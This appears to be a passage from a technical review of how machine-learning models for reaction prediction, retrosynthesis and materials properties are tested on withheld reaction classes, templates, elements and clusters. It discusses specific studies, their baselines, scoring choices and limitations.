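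With every Suzuki reaction removed from training, the model still predicted 51% of the products correctly. The training data still held other palladium and nickel couplings, such as the Stille, Negishi and Kumada reactions, which use tin, zinc or magnesium in place of boron. The team thinks these explain the remaining accuracy, but it did not remove them. Removing them would presumably have widened the gap again, and there is no obvious point at which to stop removing related reactions and call the class new.

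### Grignard esters and the meaning of one step

A Grignard reagent is a carbon fragment attached to magnesium. It attacks carbonyl groups, in which a carbon atom is double-bonded to an oxygen atom. When the target is a ketone or an aldehyde, the fragment adds only once, forming a stable intermediate that becomes an alcohol when acid is added.

With an ester, the intermediate breaks down to form a new carbonyl group, which is usually more reactive than the ester, and a second copy of the fragment then attacks the new group. For instance, methyl benzoate and methylmagnesium bromide first give the ketone acetophenone, which reacts again to give an alcohol with two new methyl groups. Patents normally record this sequence as one reaction with the alcohol as its product.

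Bradshaw and colleagues split their Grignard test set into single and double additions by counting the alcohol groups gained, a rough method that they found generally effective. On single additions, the baseline and the model that had never trained on Grignard esters both scored about 55%. On double additions, the baseline scored 91.1% and the other model 4.5%. Double additions, which made up roughly 85% of the test set judging by the overall scores, account for the whole drop in accuracy.

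The failure resembles the x₁x₂ example from the theory of unseen inputs, in which a simpler rule fitted all the training cases. Most of the Grignard reactions left in training add one fragment. They fit both the rule that the fragment adds once and the fuller rule that fragments keep adding while a reactive carbonyl group remains. Only the withheld reactions distinguish the two rules, and the model learned the simpler one.

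The team then fed the model's predicted product back in as a reactant and ran the model again. Accuracy on the double additions rose from 4.5% to 49.7%, with no further training. In the methyl benzoate example, the second round is an ordinary reaction between a Grignard reagent and a ketone, which the training data cover well. The team concluded that the model had already learned the chemistry and was missing only what patents treat as a single reaction step.

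That conclusion is fair for about half of the double additions, but it needs two qualifications. First, someone who knew the withheld class chose to run the model a second time, and did so only on the reactions that needed it. A second round on the single additions could have made correct answers wrong. Second, the number of additions matters chemically. With enough Grignard reagent, the reaction does not normally stop at the ketone, so a chemist who relied on the model's first answer would have expected the wrong compound. Even after the second round, 41 points of the gap remained.

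### Heck reactions and the meaning of one right answer

The Heck reaction joins an aromatic ring to an alkene, a molecule with a carbon–carbon double bond. Bromobenzene and styrene mostly give trans-stilbene, in which the two rings lie on opposite sides of the double bond. They can also give cis-stilbene, with both rings on the same side, or 1,1-diphenylethylene, with both rings on the same carbon. The two stilbenes differ only in stereochemistry, the arrangement of their atoms in space. 1,1-Diphenylethylene is a regioisomer of the stilbenes because the new ring is attached to a different carbon of the alkene.

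Exact matching accepts only the recorded product. Bradshaw and colleagues rescored the same predictions under looser rules:

| What counts as correct | Heck withheld | Baseline | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact recorded product | 7% | 63% | 56 |
| Any stereochemistry | 17% | 85% | 68 |
| Any stereochemistry, any regioisomer | 42% | 89% | 47 |

Ignoring stereochemistry widened the gap, since the baseline gained 22 points and the model without Heck training gained only 10. Much of the baseline's error had therefore been in stereochemistry, which was hard to predict even after training on a thousand Heck reactions. Allowing any regioisomer narrowed the gap, adding 25 points for the model without Heck training and 4 for the baseline. Evidently, a model can learn from Heck examples where on the alkene the ring attaches, but has trouble inferring this from other reactions.

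Looser scoring raised the withheld score from 7% to 42% without any change in the model, and the 7% alone would give the impression that the model could predict nothing about Heck reactions. The gap fell by only 9 points, though, so most of it remains even under the most generous scoring. The looser rules also accept errors that matter in practice. Two isomers can behave differently as drugs, and a chemist planning a synthesis needs to know which one will form.

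Other chemists had already criticized exact matching on ordinary test sets. Sabanza Gil, Bran and colleagues argued in *Holistic chemical evaluation reveals pitfalls in reaction prediction models* that measures like top-k accuracy obscure the details of a model's limitations, and proposed a broader assessment. In *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation*, Nguyen, Susanu and colleagues (2026) compared exact matching with chemical plausibility for their own model, MAELLE. They selected 5,000 test reactions for which repeated runs of MAELLE had given at least two reasonably frequent products. MAELLE's top answer matched the recorded product 60.3% of the time. A language model, without being told which system had made each prediction, rated the top answer chemically plausible 80.7% of the time.

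Comparing the two figures supports the idea that a wrong answer under exact matching may be a product that also forms in the flask. The second figure is not a corrected version of the first, however, because the team told the judge to accept minor products and sampled reactions that are ambiguous according to MAELLE. The judge also rejected about 19% of the products that chemists had recorded, so its verdicts contain many errors.

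The seen-class baseline deals with only part of this. A model trained on a thousand Grignard ester reactions learns how esters react, but also that patents write the two additions as one line. Both lessons raise the baseline, so the extrapolation gap includes both, and its size does not show how much comes from each. Rescoring and running the model again, as the team did here, can separate them, but only if the person doing it already understands the reaction class.

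### Measuring how far away a class is

Bradshaw and colleagues also measured how different the test reactions were from the training reactions, without using the model's predictions. They used fingerprints, a standard way to turn a molecule into a list of numbers. Each of the 2,048 numbers in a fingerprint indicates whether the molecule contains certain small groups of atoms, where a group is an atom and its neighbours up to two bonds away.

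A reactant fingerprint describes the starting materials. A reaction fingerprint is the fingerprint of the products minus that of the reactants, so the parts of the molecules that do not change cancel out, leaving a description of the change. The team left out solvents and catalysts, which would have dominated the comparison.

In a simplified example with five features, each row gives a feature's count in the product minus its count in the reactants.

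| Reaction | Ring–Cl | Ring–Br | Ring–boron | Ring–tin | Ring–ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloro Suzuki | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bromo Suzuki | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bromo Stille | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The cosine distance between two rows is 1 minus their cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries divided by the product of the rows' lengths. Every row has length √3, so the divisor is 3. The chloro and bromo Suzuki rows agree in two entries, which gives a similarity of 2/3 and a distance of 1/3. The chloro Suzuki and bromo Stille rows agree in one, which gives a distance of 2/3. If the training data contain bromo Suzuki couplings, a withheld chloro coupling has a close neighbour. Without them, its nearest neighbour in this small table is twice as far away.

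For each test reaction, the team averaged the distance to its five nearest training reactions, once with reactant fingerprints and once with reaction fingerprints. Testing on unseen patents or authors instead of a random split mainly increased the reactant distance, since a patent often contains one reaction run on many similar molecules. In the time splits, both distances grew as the years passed. Withholding a class increased the reaction distance more than the reactant distance, so a class holdout mostly tests a new transformation on fairly familiar molecules.

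The distances also tracked difficulty to some extent. Larger distances were more common for the Grignard ester, Heck and all-Suzuki splits, which had the larger gaps, than for the chloro and triflyloxy splits, which had the smaller ones. With five classes the relationship is only suggestive, but it makes fingerprint distance an easily computed first estimate of how hard a withheld class will be. The team suggested using it to design harder tests.

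Fingerprints also miss some kinds of similarity. The Grignard ester reactions were far from the training data by this measure, but many of the double additions turned out to be two familiar reactions in a row. The fingerprints are based on the difference between the final product and the starting materials, so they don't capture the familiar intermediate. A distance based on individual steps would have put these double additions much closer to the training data.

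*CompleteRXN* (2026) applies the general idea to a different task, filling in molecules missing from reaction records. It groups reactions by similarity and keeps each group on one side of the split. A harder version tests only on groups that are isolated from the others and have many atoms missing.

### Later tests with other models

Bradshaw and colleagues published their study in *ACS Central Science* in March 2025. Because the Pistachio database is proprietary, they could release the code that creates the splits but not the splits themselves, so only someone with access to the database can repeat the test exactly. Their study covers one kind of model, and they left the comparison of architectures, including models that represent reaction mechanisms, to future work.

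Nguyen and colleagues made such a comparison on an open collection of about 480,000 patent reactions, with a class holdout of their own. MAELLE starts from the reactants and moves pairs of electrons between atoms and bonds until it reaches a product, instead of writing the product out as a string. Any part of the molecule not involved in the reaction therefore carries over automatically. The team withheld 12 named classes that form esters other than methyl esters, 1,779 reactions in all. They also deleted eight ester-forming classes of ambiguous type from every set, to keep information about the withheld chemistry from leaking into training.

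On ordinary test reactions, MAELLE and the three models compared with it all had top-10 accuracy of about 90%. On the withheld esters, MAELLE did best, clearly ahead of MEGAN, a model that edits the bonds of the reactants directly. Graph2SMILES, which writes its predictions as strings, did worse than MAELLE on the esters but better on the collection's standard benchmark, where the test reactions resemble the training ones. Its top-1 accuracy on that benchmark was 90.3%, against 87.2% for MAELLE.

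Nguyen's team suggests that MAELLE's training data included other reactions with intermediate states similar to those of ester formation, such as the coupling of acids with amines to make amides. This would be the same effect as with the Suzuki relatives, but the team did not remove the amide couplings to check. It also did not train a baseline with some of these esters included. The comparison between models is still fair, since all of them were tested on the same reactions, but it doesn't show how much better each would have done with such training.

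A separate test by the same team shows why it helps to know how a model builds its answer. It used only products above 529 daltons, while the training products averaged 312. As the products grew heavier, accuracy fell quickly for the Molecular Transformer and less for Graph2SMILES, but stayed steady for MAELLE and MEGAN. One reaction was a simple amide coupling on a molecule with a very large ring. The two editing models, MAELLE and MEGAN, predicted it correctly, but the two string-writing models failed to reproduce the ring. Such errors have nothing to do with the reaction type, but in a class holdout without a baseline they would look like a failure to extrapolate.

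Joung, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws*, went further and trained their model, FlowER, on the individual steps of each reaction's mechanism. FlowER predicts one step at a time, starting each from the result of the last, so nobody has to decide in advance how many steps make up one recorded reaction, which was the difficulty with the Grignard esters. But chemists had to supply the steps, in the form of 1,220 hand-written templates for 252 reaction classes.

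FlowER's results on unfamiliar classes come from fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on the new class. Joung's team trained it on 240 classes and reports strong performance on unseen ones after only 32 examples. *Predicting Chemical Reaction Outcomes Based on Electron Movements Using Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar test of the model Reactron on 16 reaction types from a textbook. After training on two examples of each type, Reactron correctly predicted the third for 13 of the 16, while four other models given the same examples failed on most types. This test is very small, with only one reaction per type. Neither result is a class holdout, because the models trained on examples of the class. They are closer to seen-class baselines with very few training examples. In the patent time splits, a string-writing model whose training set included 306 Buchwald–Hartwig reactions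 still got two thirds of the test reactions wrong.

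## Retrosynthesis and models designed for new reaction types

Chemists usually know which molecule they want to make and work backward to find starting materials, a process called retrosynthesis. A one-step retrosynthesis model takes a product and returns ranked sets of starting materials. Planning software reapplies the model to those materials until it reaches compounds that suppliers sell.

Retrosynthesis has less definite answers than forward prediction because the same product can often be made from different reactants. Acetanilide, for example, forms when aniline reacts with acetyl chloride, acetic anhydride, or hot acetic acid. All three are good answers, but a patent usually records only the one its chemists used, and top-k accuracy counts only that one as correct.

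### Reaction templates and the hope of new chemistry

A reaction template is a rule that describes which bonds change in a reaction and leaves out the rest of the molecule. One template for amides matches a carbon that has a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to nitrogen. It breaks the carbon–nitrogen bond, then adds OH to the carbon and H to the nitrogen. Applied to acetanilide, it gives acetic acid and aniline. Software extracts templates from recorded reactions by comparing each atom's surroundings before and after the reaction.

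A template-based model learns which template from a fixed list to apply to a given product. A template-free model generates the starting materials directly as a string, or edits the product's bonds and atoms. Because it isn't limited to a list, it can generate a combination that is not in its training data, and developers often presented this as a way to find new reactions. Chen and Jung's 2024 study tested that claim.

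### 3,277 reactions with unseen templates

Chen and Jung extracted the templates from the 40,000 training reactions of USPTO-50k, a standard collection of patent reactions. They searched 40,000 test reactions from a larger collection, USPTO-480k, and found 3,277 that shared no template with the training reactions. For comparison, they drew another 3,277 at random from the rest. Their templates ignored which elements take part, so replacing chlorine with bromine did not make a reaction new. These templates covered 99.8% of USPTO-50k's own test set, so the reactions they missed were unusual.

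The three template-free models included the recorded starting materials in their ten predictions for 9, 26 and 9 of the 3,277 reactions with unseen templates, at most 0.79%. Their accuracy on the comparison reactions was 70 to 79%. LocalRetro, a template-based model, scored 94.7% on the comparison reactions and zero on the reactions with unseen templates.

The study also used a round-trip check, which feeds the proposed starting materials to a forward model and accepts the proposal if the model predicts the original product. If the recorded synthesis of acetanilide uses acetic anhydride and the retrosynthesis model proposes acetyl chloride, exact matching rejects the proposal, but a round-trip check with a competent forward model accepts it. Proposing benzene and acetamide would fail both tests. The forward model in this study was a Molecular Transformer, which predicted the recorded product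 for 94.0% of the tested reactions.

The results below are for the 3,277 products whose recorded reaction had an unseen template, with ten proposals per product.

| Model | Share of proposals with a novel template | Familiar-template proposals that passed | Novel-template proposals that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 17.6% | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| Retroformer | 18.2% | 70.4% | 21.5% |
| Chemformer | 1.6% | 73.2% | 24.4% |

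Chen and Jung concluded that more than half of the novel reactions were chemically implausible. Many of the most common ones treated a nucleophile, an electron-rich group that normally attacks another molecule, as the group that leaves. Others simply split a carbon–nitrogen bond. The plain Transformer's novel proposals passed about as often as its familiar ones, but mainly because its familiar ones were poor.

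### How much the near-zero score can bear

Exact matching rejects many workable answers. Tran, Roh and Coley (2026), in *Quantifying the failure modes of current one-step retrosynthesis models*, measured this on ordinary test reactions from documents that the models had not trained on. Top-10 accuracy rose by 12 to 15 points when they ignored the leaving groups, the parts of the starting materials that do not end up in the product. They still recommend scoring against recorded reactions, because only those have been shown to work.

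This cannot explain the collapse by itself, because the models scored 70 to 79% on familiar reactions, which also have alternatives. But alternatives probably matter more for the unseen templates. If a patent made an ordinary molecule by an unusual reaction, a model will tend to suggest the ordinary reaction. The round-trip results support this, since 70% of Retroformer's familiar proposals for these products passed, as did 73% of Chemformer's. Exact matching counted nearly all of them as failures, though a chemist might have found a usable synthesis among them. The near-zero score is therefore good evidence that the models could not reproduce unfamiliar reactions, but they may still have been able to suggest a way to make the molecules.

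LocalRetro's score of zero on the 3,277 reactions is uninformative. Chen and Jung selected these reactions because no template from the training set described them, and LocalRetro uses only templates from that set.

The training set was also small. In 2026 Chen and Jung, with Jonghwi Choe, published an expanded study that retrained four template-free models on two collections. For training, they used reactions with the most common templates, which covered 80% of each collection. They used reactions with rarer templates for validation and testing.

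| Collection | Training reactions | Training templates | Test reactions | Test templates | Top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO-50k | 39,982 | 45 | 5,018 | 835 | 2.0–2.8% |
| USPTO-480k | 383,784 | 232 | 48,730 | 19,321 | 0.3–0.8% |

Training on nearly ten times as many reactions did not help, but the two test sets differ. The larger one has about 2.5 reactions per template, compared with 6 in the smaller one, so its reactions are rarer, and some of its templates probably come from errors in the records. Even the larger training set contains only 232 templates, so both training sets are small by Baxter's measure, the number of tasks.

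Tanovic, Wieczorek and Duarte (2025), in *An exploration of dataset bias in single-step retrosynthesis prediction*, varied the number of reactions and the number of templates separately. Adding reactions without adding templates improved LocalRetro very little. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 templates raised top-5 round-trip accuracy but lowered top-10 accuracy.

The 2026 study also examined the round-trip check itself by searching SciFinder, a database of published chemistry, for reactions similar to the five novel templates that each model proposed most often. The forward model had accepted about 91% of the proposals that used one template for oxidising sulphur compounds, although the oxidising agent was an invented molecule that resembled a real one. It had rejected every proposal that used a template for making aryl ketones, a reaction with published precedents. This is a serious weakness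 for judging discovery, because a forward model trained on known reactions is likely to reject a truly new one.

Most of the feasible novel proposals were slight extensions of known reactions. For example, Chemformer had trained on reactions that protect an oxygen atom by attaching a silicon group, and it proposed doing the same to sulphur.

### The size of a template

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) showed in *RetroOOD* that the result depends strongly on how much of the molecule a template includes. A minimal template covers only the atoms whose bonds change, while a larger one, which they call a retro-template, also covers their neighbours. Each reaction has exactly one minimal template, but several retro-templates can lead from the same product to the same starting materials. They compare minimal templates to the labels "cat" and "dog", which exclude each other, and retro-templates to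 "bulldog" and "short-haired dog", which can both fit one photograph.

One study retrained five models on USPTO-50k, each time withholding about 5,000 reactions with uncommon templates. Withholding retro-templates gave a top-1 accuracy of 19 to 27%, compared with 47 to 53% on familiar ones. Withholding minimal templates reduced it almost to zero. This agrees with the result of Chen and Jung, whose templates also left out most of the detail.

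Template-based models can sometimes predict the recorded starting materials of a reaction whose retro-template was withheld from training, because another template on their lists leads to the same answer. GLN and MHN did so for 23% and 19% of such reactions. The template-free Molecular Transformer scored 24%, only one percentage point more than GLN.

Yu's team then added reactions to the training data that looked feasible but that no patent in the collection recorded. The Molecular Transformer's top-10 accuracy on withheld retro-templates rose from 44% to 56%. The added reactions had very little effect on withheld minimal templates, because the team could build them only from templates already in the training set. Still, the model occasionally combined parts of several minimal templates into one that was not in the training set.

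### Learning the steps that reactions share

Chemists explain most organic reactions as a series of steps in which pairs of electrons move between atoms. Reactions with different names often share steps, so a model that learns these steps may be able to handle a new reaction type by recombining them.

The closest test to Chen and Jung's in forward reaction prediction is of Reactron, the electron-movement model from the same laboratory that learned textbook reactions from two examples of each type. In *Predicting Chemical Reaction Outcomes Based on Electron Movements Using Machine Learning*, the team labelled reactions from about 500 common templates with their mechanisms and withheld the 100 least common templates from training. Top-1 accuracy was 96.4% on all test reactions and 48.5% on those with withheld templates. Accuracy on the mechanism fell further, from 94.8% to 36.7%, so Reactron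 sometimes reached the right product by steps that differed from the labelled ones. The withheld templates were only moderately rare, whereas Chen and Jung's lay outside everything in the training set.

FlowER, which also predicts one step at a time, was tested more strictly. It represents the reacting molecules as a table with a row and a column for each atom, whose entries give the number of electrons that atoms share or leave unshared. Each step moves electrons around the table without changing the total, so FlowER cannot create or destroy atoms. Joung and colleagues withheld 12 reaction types completely from training. Before FlowER was trained on any examples of these types, its top-1 accuracy ranged from 0% on some to over 90% on others.

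The high scores were mostly on reaction types whose steps also occur in other reactions. FlowER always got the final neutralising step of the Staudinger reduction right, even though it had not trained on that reaction. It was right 27% of the time on the step of the Negishi coupling in which a carbon fragment moves from zinc to palladium. The patent data contained nothing like this step, but a supplementary dataset had a few reactions involving zinc. Joung's team suggests that extrapolation to a new reaction type may be interpolation between known steps. Similarly, shared attributes were enough to predict the withheld element in the invented table.

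The team also ran FlowER on 22,000 reactions from 2024 patents that the classification software could not name. It recovered the recorded product for 351 of them, or 1.6%. One of these was a synthesis of pyrazoles, a family of ring-shaped molecules, by a reaction missing from FlowER's training data. FlowER took ten steps to reach the two recorded products. The patent database listed no reagents for this reaction, so the researchers supplied acid and water. The search over all 22,000 reactions was narrow, which may partly explain the low rate. Some of the 351 probably combine several familiar reactions that were recorded as one.

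Reactron was used to look for new reactions more directly. After training on all the data, it predicted the outcomes of three million combinations of known starting materials with reagents from other reactions. In these predictions, 2,283 pairings of a template with a set of reagents consistently gave a new transformation, and some matched reactions already in the literature. The share of the 2,283 that would work was not estimated. The competing models reproduced none of 100 sampled predictions, but this only measures agreement with Reactron, which may have been wrong.

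### Withholding esterifications

In a 2026 test, the electron-moving model MAELLE did best on withheld esterifications. The test was easier than its description suggests, because Nguyen and colleagues did not withhold reactions that make methyl esters. An ethyl ester has one more carbon atom than a methyl ester, in a part of the molecule that does not react. Methyl esterification is therefore more similar to the withheld reactions than amide couplings are, which Nguyen's team thinks helped MAELLE. Having methyl esterification in training would help all the models, so it explains part of their scores but not MAELLE's lead.

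The 12 withheld classes also varied in their chemistry, although they all form the same type of product. They included ethyl esterification, the Yamaguchi reaction (which forms large rings), and the Baeyer–Villiger oxidation (which inserts an oxygen atom beside a carbonyl group). The oxidation has little in common with joining an acid to an alcohol, so an average over the whole set combines reactions that closely resemble the training reactions with others that resemble them much less.

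Defining reaction classes by their bond changes would produce different held-out sets. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-trained Reaction Embedding Descriptor Capturing Bond Transformation Patterns*, regrouped the reactions in USPTO-50k, which have 50 named types, using a model trained to recognise plausible bond changes. Reactions named as methylations were spread over nearly all of the 50 new groups. One new group contained two reactions with different named types, one that attaches a protecting group to nitrogen and one that couples an acid with an amine.

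MAELLE infers a set of electron moves by finding the shortest way to get from reactants to products, so it needs no mechanisms written by chemists. To see whether these moves resemble real mechanisms, the team trained MAELLE on FlowER's data and compared its steps with the labelled ones. Over 64 attempts per reaction, it formed 99.6% of the bonds that last into the product but only 29.6% of the temporary ones. The idea that MAELLE carries over shared steps from amides to esters is therefore plausible only for simplified steps.

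### Adapting to a new type from a few examples

Earlier work fine-tuned reaction models on large sets of examples, including 9,959 Heck reactions in one case and 2,254 Baeyer–Villiger oxidations in another. FlowER was fine-tuned on 32 examples of each withheld reaction type, and its top-1 accuracy was then above 80% on 11 of the 12 types.

The exception was transamidation, in which one amine replaces another in an amide. FlowER's training data had many mixtures of amides and amines that did not react with each other, and Joung's team thinks the model had learned to predict no reaction.

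The extrapolation gap, measured as the gain from fine-tuning, was more than 80 percentage points for the type or types that rose from 0% to above 80%. A type that started above 90% had little room to improve.

Su's team withheld the Chan–Lam coupling class entirely from training, but people who already knew about the coupling chose the two older reactions for the model's extra training. Yu and colleagues also point out that researchers use "zero-shot", meaning prediction without examples, inconsistently. Some use it for new templates, while Su's team uses it for a new reaction type.

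Learning a reaction type from 32 examples would help a laboratory that has just found a reaction and run it a few dozen times. It would not help find the reaction, because someone has to obtain the 32 examples first.

### Why the forward and backward scores differ

Models trained on the same reactions can score very differently on predicting products (forward) and predicting reactants (backward). Suppose that every reaction using acetic anhydride is missing from training but reactions using acetyl chloride remain. A forward model given aniline and acetic anhydride can treat the anhydride like the chloride and correctly predict acetanilide. A backward model given acetanilide must predict acetic anhydride to match the record. It will probably predict acetyl chloride, which would work in the lab but counts as wrong. On this class, the forward model could score 100% and the backward model 0%.

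The chloro Suzuki couplings were easy to predict in the forward direction for the same reason. A forward model can also use the reagents as clues to the reaction, whereas a retrosynthesis model has to choose the reaction.

Direction alone does not explain the difference, because forward models also fail when the withheld class contains a step unlike anything in training, as FlowER did on some types. Chen and Jung tested every template missing from a small training set, most of them rare, while the forward tests withheld a few chosen classes and usually left closely related ones in training. The two kinds of study also used different models. To separate these causes, a study would need to test the same withheld class in both directions, with the same kind of model and a baseline for each direction.

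## Materials tested on unseen families and elements

A crystal has one formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when it forms from its elements, and a superconductor has one critical temperature, below which its electrical resistance vanishes. Researchers can therefore compare a model's prediction with the recorded value, unlike in retrosynthesis, where several answers can be good. They still have to decide which materials to withhold from training, and two influential studies that decided differently got almost opposite results.

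### Withholding one cluster at a time

Meredig and colleagues, who described the "lookup table" problem with the cuprate superconductors, also proposed a way to withhold families without asking a chemist to name them. They represent each material by numbers computed from its chemical formula, such as averages of its elements' properties. The k-means algorithm then sorts the materials into k clusters. It picks k starting points, assigns each material to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

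The whole procedure is called leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation:

1. Rescale the inputs so that they all have a similar spread.
2. Sort the materials into k clusters.
3. Withhold one cluster, train on the others, and predict the withheld one. Do this for each cluster in turn.
4. Repeat with every k from 2 to 10, and report the median score and how much it varies.

A model's prediction for yttrium barium copper oxide, a cuprate that superconducts at around 90 kelvin, depended on whether other cuprates were in its training set. Ordinary cross-validation withholds a random part of the data at a time, so other cuprates stayed in the training set and the model predicted a very high critical temperature for the compound. Under leave-one-cluster-out, the model had no cuprates to train on and predicted a below-average critical temperature, which would have placed one of the best superconductors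 in the lower half of a ranked list of candidates.

The team compared three kinds of model on several datasets. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different part of the data. Ridge regression is a linear model that keeps its weights small. The third model is a lookup table that returns the recorded value of the closest training material. The scores below are correlations between predicted and true values.

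| Dataset | Forest, random split | Lookup, random split | Forest, cluster withheld | Lookup, cluster withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors (critical temperature) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Thermoelectrics (efficiency) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Steels (fatigue strength) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Steel had the largest drop in score, but its score on withheld clusters also varied the most with the number of clusters, with a median of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.37. Ridge regression fell from 0.98 to −0.41 on the steels, so its predictions for withheld clusters tended to rise as the true values fell.

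### Why the lookup table is an essential baseline

The lookup model cannot extrapolate because it can only repeat values it has stored. Its score shows how well a model could do by copying. On a random split of the superconductors, it scored 0.85 and the forest scored 0.87, so a model could do nearly as well as the forest without learning any relationship between composition and critical temperature.

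With a cluster of superconductors withheld, the lookup model, which copies the nearest known material, scored 0.50, better than the forest's 0.30. Without that comparison, the forest's score could look like modest success. Perhaps the forest did worse because its trees use one input at a time, so a single misleading input can send an unfamiliar material down the wrong branch, while the lookup model compares all the inputs at once. The forest did better than the lookup model on the thermoelectrics and steels.

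A forest predicts an average of training values, so its prediction cannot exceed the highest of them. With the cuprates left out of training, neither model can predict a critical temperature above the highest one among the remaining superconductors. Part of the failure on yttrium barium copper oxide therefore comes from the choice of model.

Citrine Informatics, where Meredig did this work, still uses leave-one-cluster-out. Venetos, Brown and colleagues (2026, *Citrine Informatics*) list it among the checks that replace random held-out splits in their account of the company's commercial software.

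### Clusters of very different sizes

K-means does not control how many materials end up in each cluster, and on materials data the sizes can differ by factors of a hundred or more. Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022), in *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation*, explain why this spoils the test. If one of ten clusters holds 90% of the materials, withholding it leaves the model with a tenth of the data, and a low score may show only that the training set was small. (Training a second model on a random tenth of the whole dataset would show how much of the loss came from size alone.)

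To fix this, they apply the radial basis function exp(−x²) to the inputs before clustering. K-means separates groups with straight cuts. Suppose one family of materials has x near 0 and another has x near −2 or 2. No single cut separates the two families. The function maps 0 to 1 and both −2 and 2 to about 0.02, so one cut is then enough.

This step made the clusters more even in size, and fewer models failed to learn anything usable from the remaining data. It affects only the split, so the model can train on any representation. Durdy's team points out that more even clusters are not necessarily more sensible chemically, and the function distorts the distances between materials, so the step makes the scores easier to interpret but does not make the clusters better families.

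The same study tested whether chemical knowledge in the inputs helps by replacing elements' real properties, such as radius and electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts electrons), with random numbers. Forests did about as well with the random numbers on most tasks. The main exception was predicting band gaps, which determine whether a material conducts and which light it absorbs. These comparisons used random splits, where nearly every element in a test material also occurs in training, so the model only needs to tell the elements apart. They therefore don't test the argument that a model needs attributes to predict a withheld element.

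### Seven hundred withheld groups

Li and colleagues (*Communications Materials*, 2025) chose their groups by chemical and structural labels instead of by clustering, and most of their scores were good. Their tests used three databases of computed properties, with about 76,000, 146,000 and one million entries. They concentrated on formation energy and skipped any group with fewer than 200 materials. The models ranged from boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, to ALIGNN, a neural network that treats a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds.

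The team measured performance with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to the total squared error of always guessing the group's average. A perfect model scores 1, a model equally accurate to guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

On the Materials Project database of 146,000 entries, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that withheld one element, compared with 68% for the boosted trees. Larger groups were harder, but ALIGNN still scored 0.95 to 0.97 on the fourth, fifth and sixth rows of the periodic table when the team withheld a whole row. It also scored above 0.95 on every withheld space group, the finest class of crystal symmetry tested.

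Li's team assembled a small dataset of about 1,200 structures containing only the six neighbouring metals from chromium to copper. Boosted trees trained on five of the metals scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on the sixth, against 0.93 on a random split, so good scores on an unseen metal did not require a large model or a large dataset.

These scores depend on what the models receive as input. ALIGNN and the trees describe each element by attributes such as electronegativity and its place in the periodic table. A language model that read text descriptions of crystals scored well on a random split but was the worst model in most tests that withheld an element. The team suggests this is because it treats an element's symbol as an arbitrary token. The same model did much better in tests that withheld crystal symmetries, where it had trained on all the elements.

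### Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen

The failures were concentrated among the nonmetals, and hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the worst. R² fell below 0 in some cases for hydrogen and fluorine. These tests have no baseline showing how well the models predict the same compounds when the element is included in training. However, ALIGNN's R² was 0.996 on a random split that included compounds of all three elements, so these compounds are probably not especially hard for a model that has trained on the same elements.

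Predictions with a very low R² can still be useful. Suppose three compounds have true formation energies of −3, −2 and −1, and a model predicts −2, −1 and 0. The squared errors add up to 3. Predicting the average, −2, for every compound would give squared errors that add up to 2, so the model's R² is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. Yet the model ranks the compounds perfectly, and subtracting 1 from every prediction would correct them all.

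ALIGNN's errors were partly of this kind. It consistently overestimated the formation energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still correlated with the true values, at about 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen. A researcher looking for the most stable oxides could have used the predictions to rank them. Correcting the bias would require measured or computed energies for some oxides, though, so oxides would no longer be an unseen class.

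Li and colleagues investigated why hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were difficult. The size of the remaining training set was only weakly related to the score. Electronegativity alone didn't explain the difficulty either, since ALIGNN scored above 0.96 on each of sulphur, chlorine and bromine, which also attract electrons strongly. The team then trained a second model to predict the first model's errors and checked which inputs it relied on. For the three difficult elements, inputs describing the composition mattered far more than inputs describing the arrangement of atoms. The difficulty was chemical, because the relationship between composition and energy in these compounds is unlike the one in the rest of the data.

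The ranking of models also changed on these elements. The random forest, one of the weakest models on random splits, was the best or second best on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. ALIGNN had by far the lowest errors on the easier elements. A team that chose its model by random-split score would have picked the wrong one for the harder elements, where the choice mattered most.

### New by label and new by representation

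Li and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two kinds of out-of-distribution test set. A test set is statistically out-of-distribution if some attribute, such as the elements present, is distributed differently than in the training set, which is true of every class holdout. It is representationally out-of-distribution if its materials lie outside the region that the training materials occupy in the model's representation. Most of the withheld groups were out-of-distribution only in the statistical sense.

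To measure coverage, the team took the numbers that represent each material inside the model and compressed them to a two-dimensional map with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours close together. It then estimated how densely the training materials fill each part of the map by placing a small bell-shaped bump on every training material and averaging the bumps. A test material counts as covered if the density at its position is above 0.001.

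In a one-dimensional example, the training points are at 0, 1 and 2 and the bumps have width 1. The density is about 0.29 at position 1 and about 0.00005 at position 6, so a test point at 1 is covered and one at 6 is not.

| Withheld group | Numbers used for the map | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium compounds | ALIGNN's own | 76% |
| Oxygen compounds | ALIGNN's own | 13% |
| Hydrogen compounds | ALIGNN's own | 13% |
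| Compounds of five or more elements | ALIGNN's own | 92% |
| Compounds with an element from the fifth row | Fixed descriptors | 93% |

Predictions within a group were also better for covered compounds. ALIGNN's R² was above 0.9 on the covered oxygen compounds and close to 0 on the rest. On the covered hydrogen compounds it was 0.8. The relationship was weaker for single materials. The average error tended to fall as density rose, but some predictions in dense regions were still poor.

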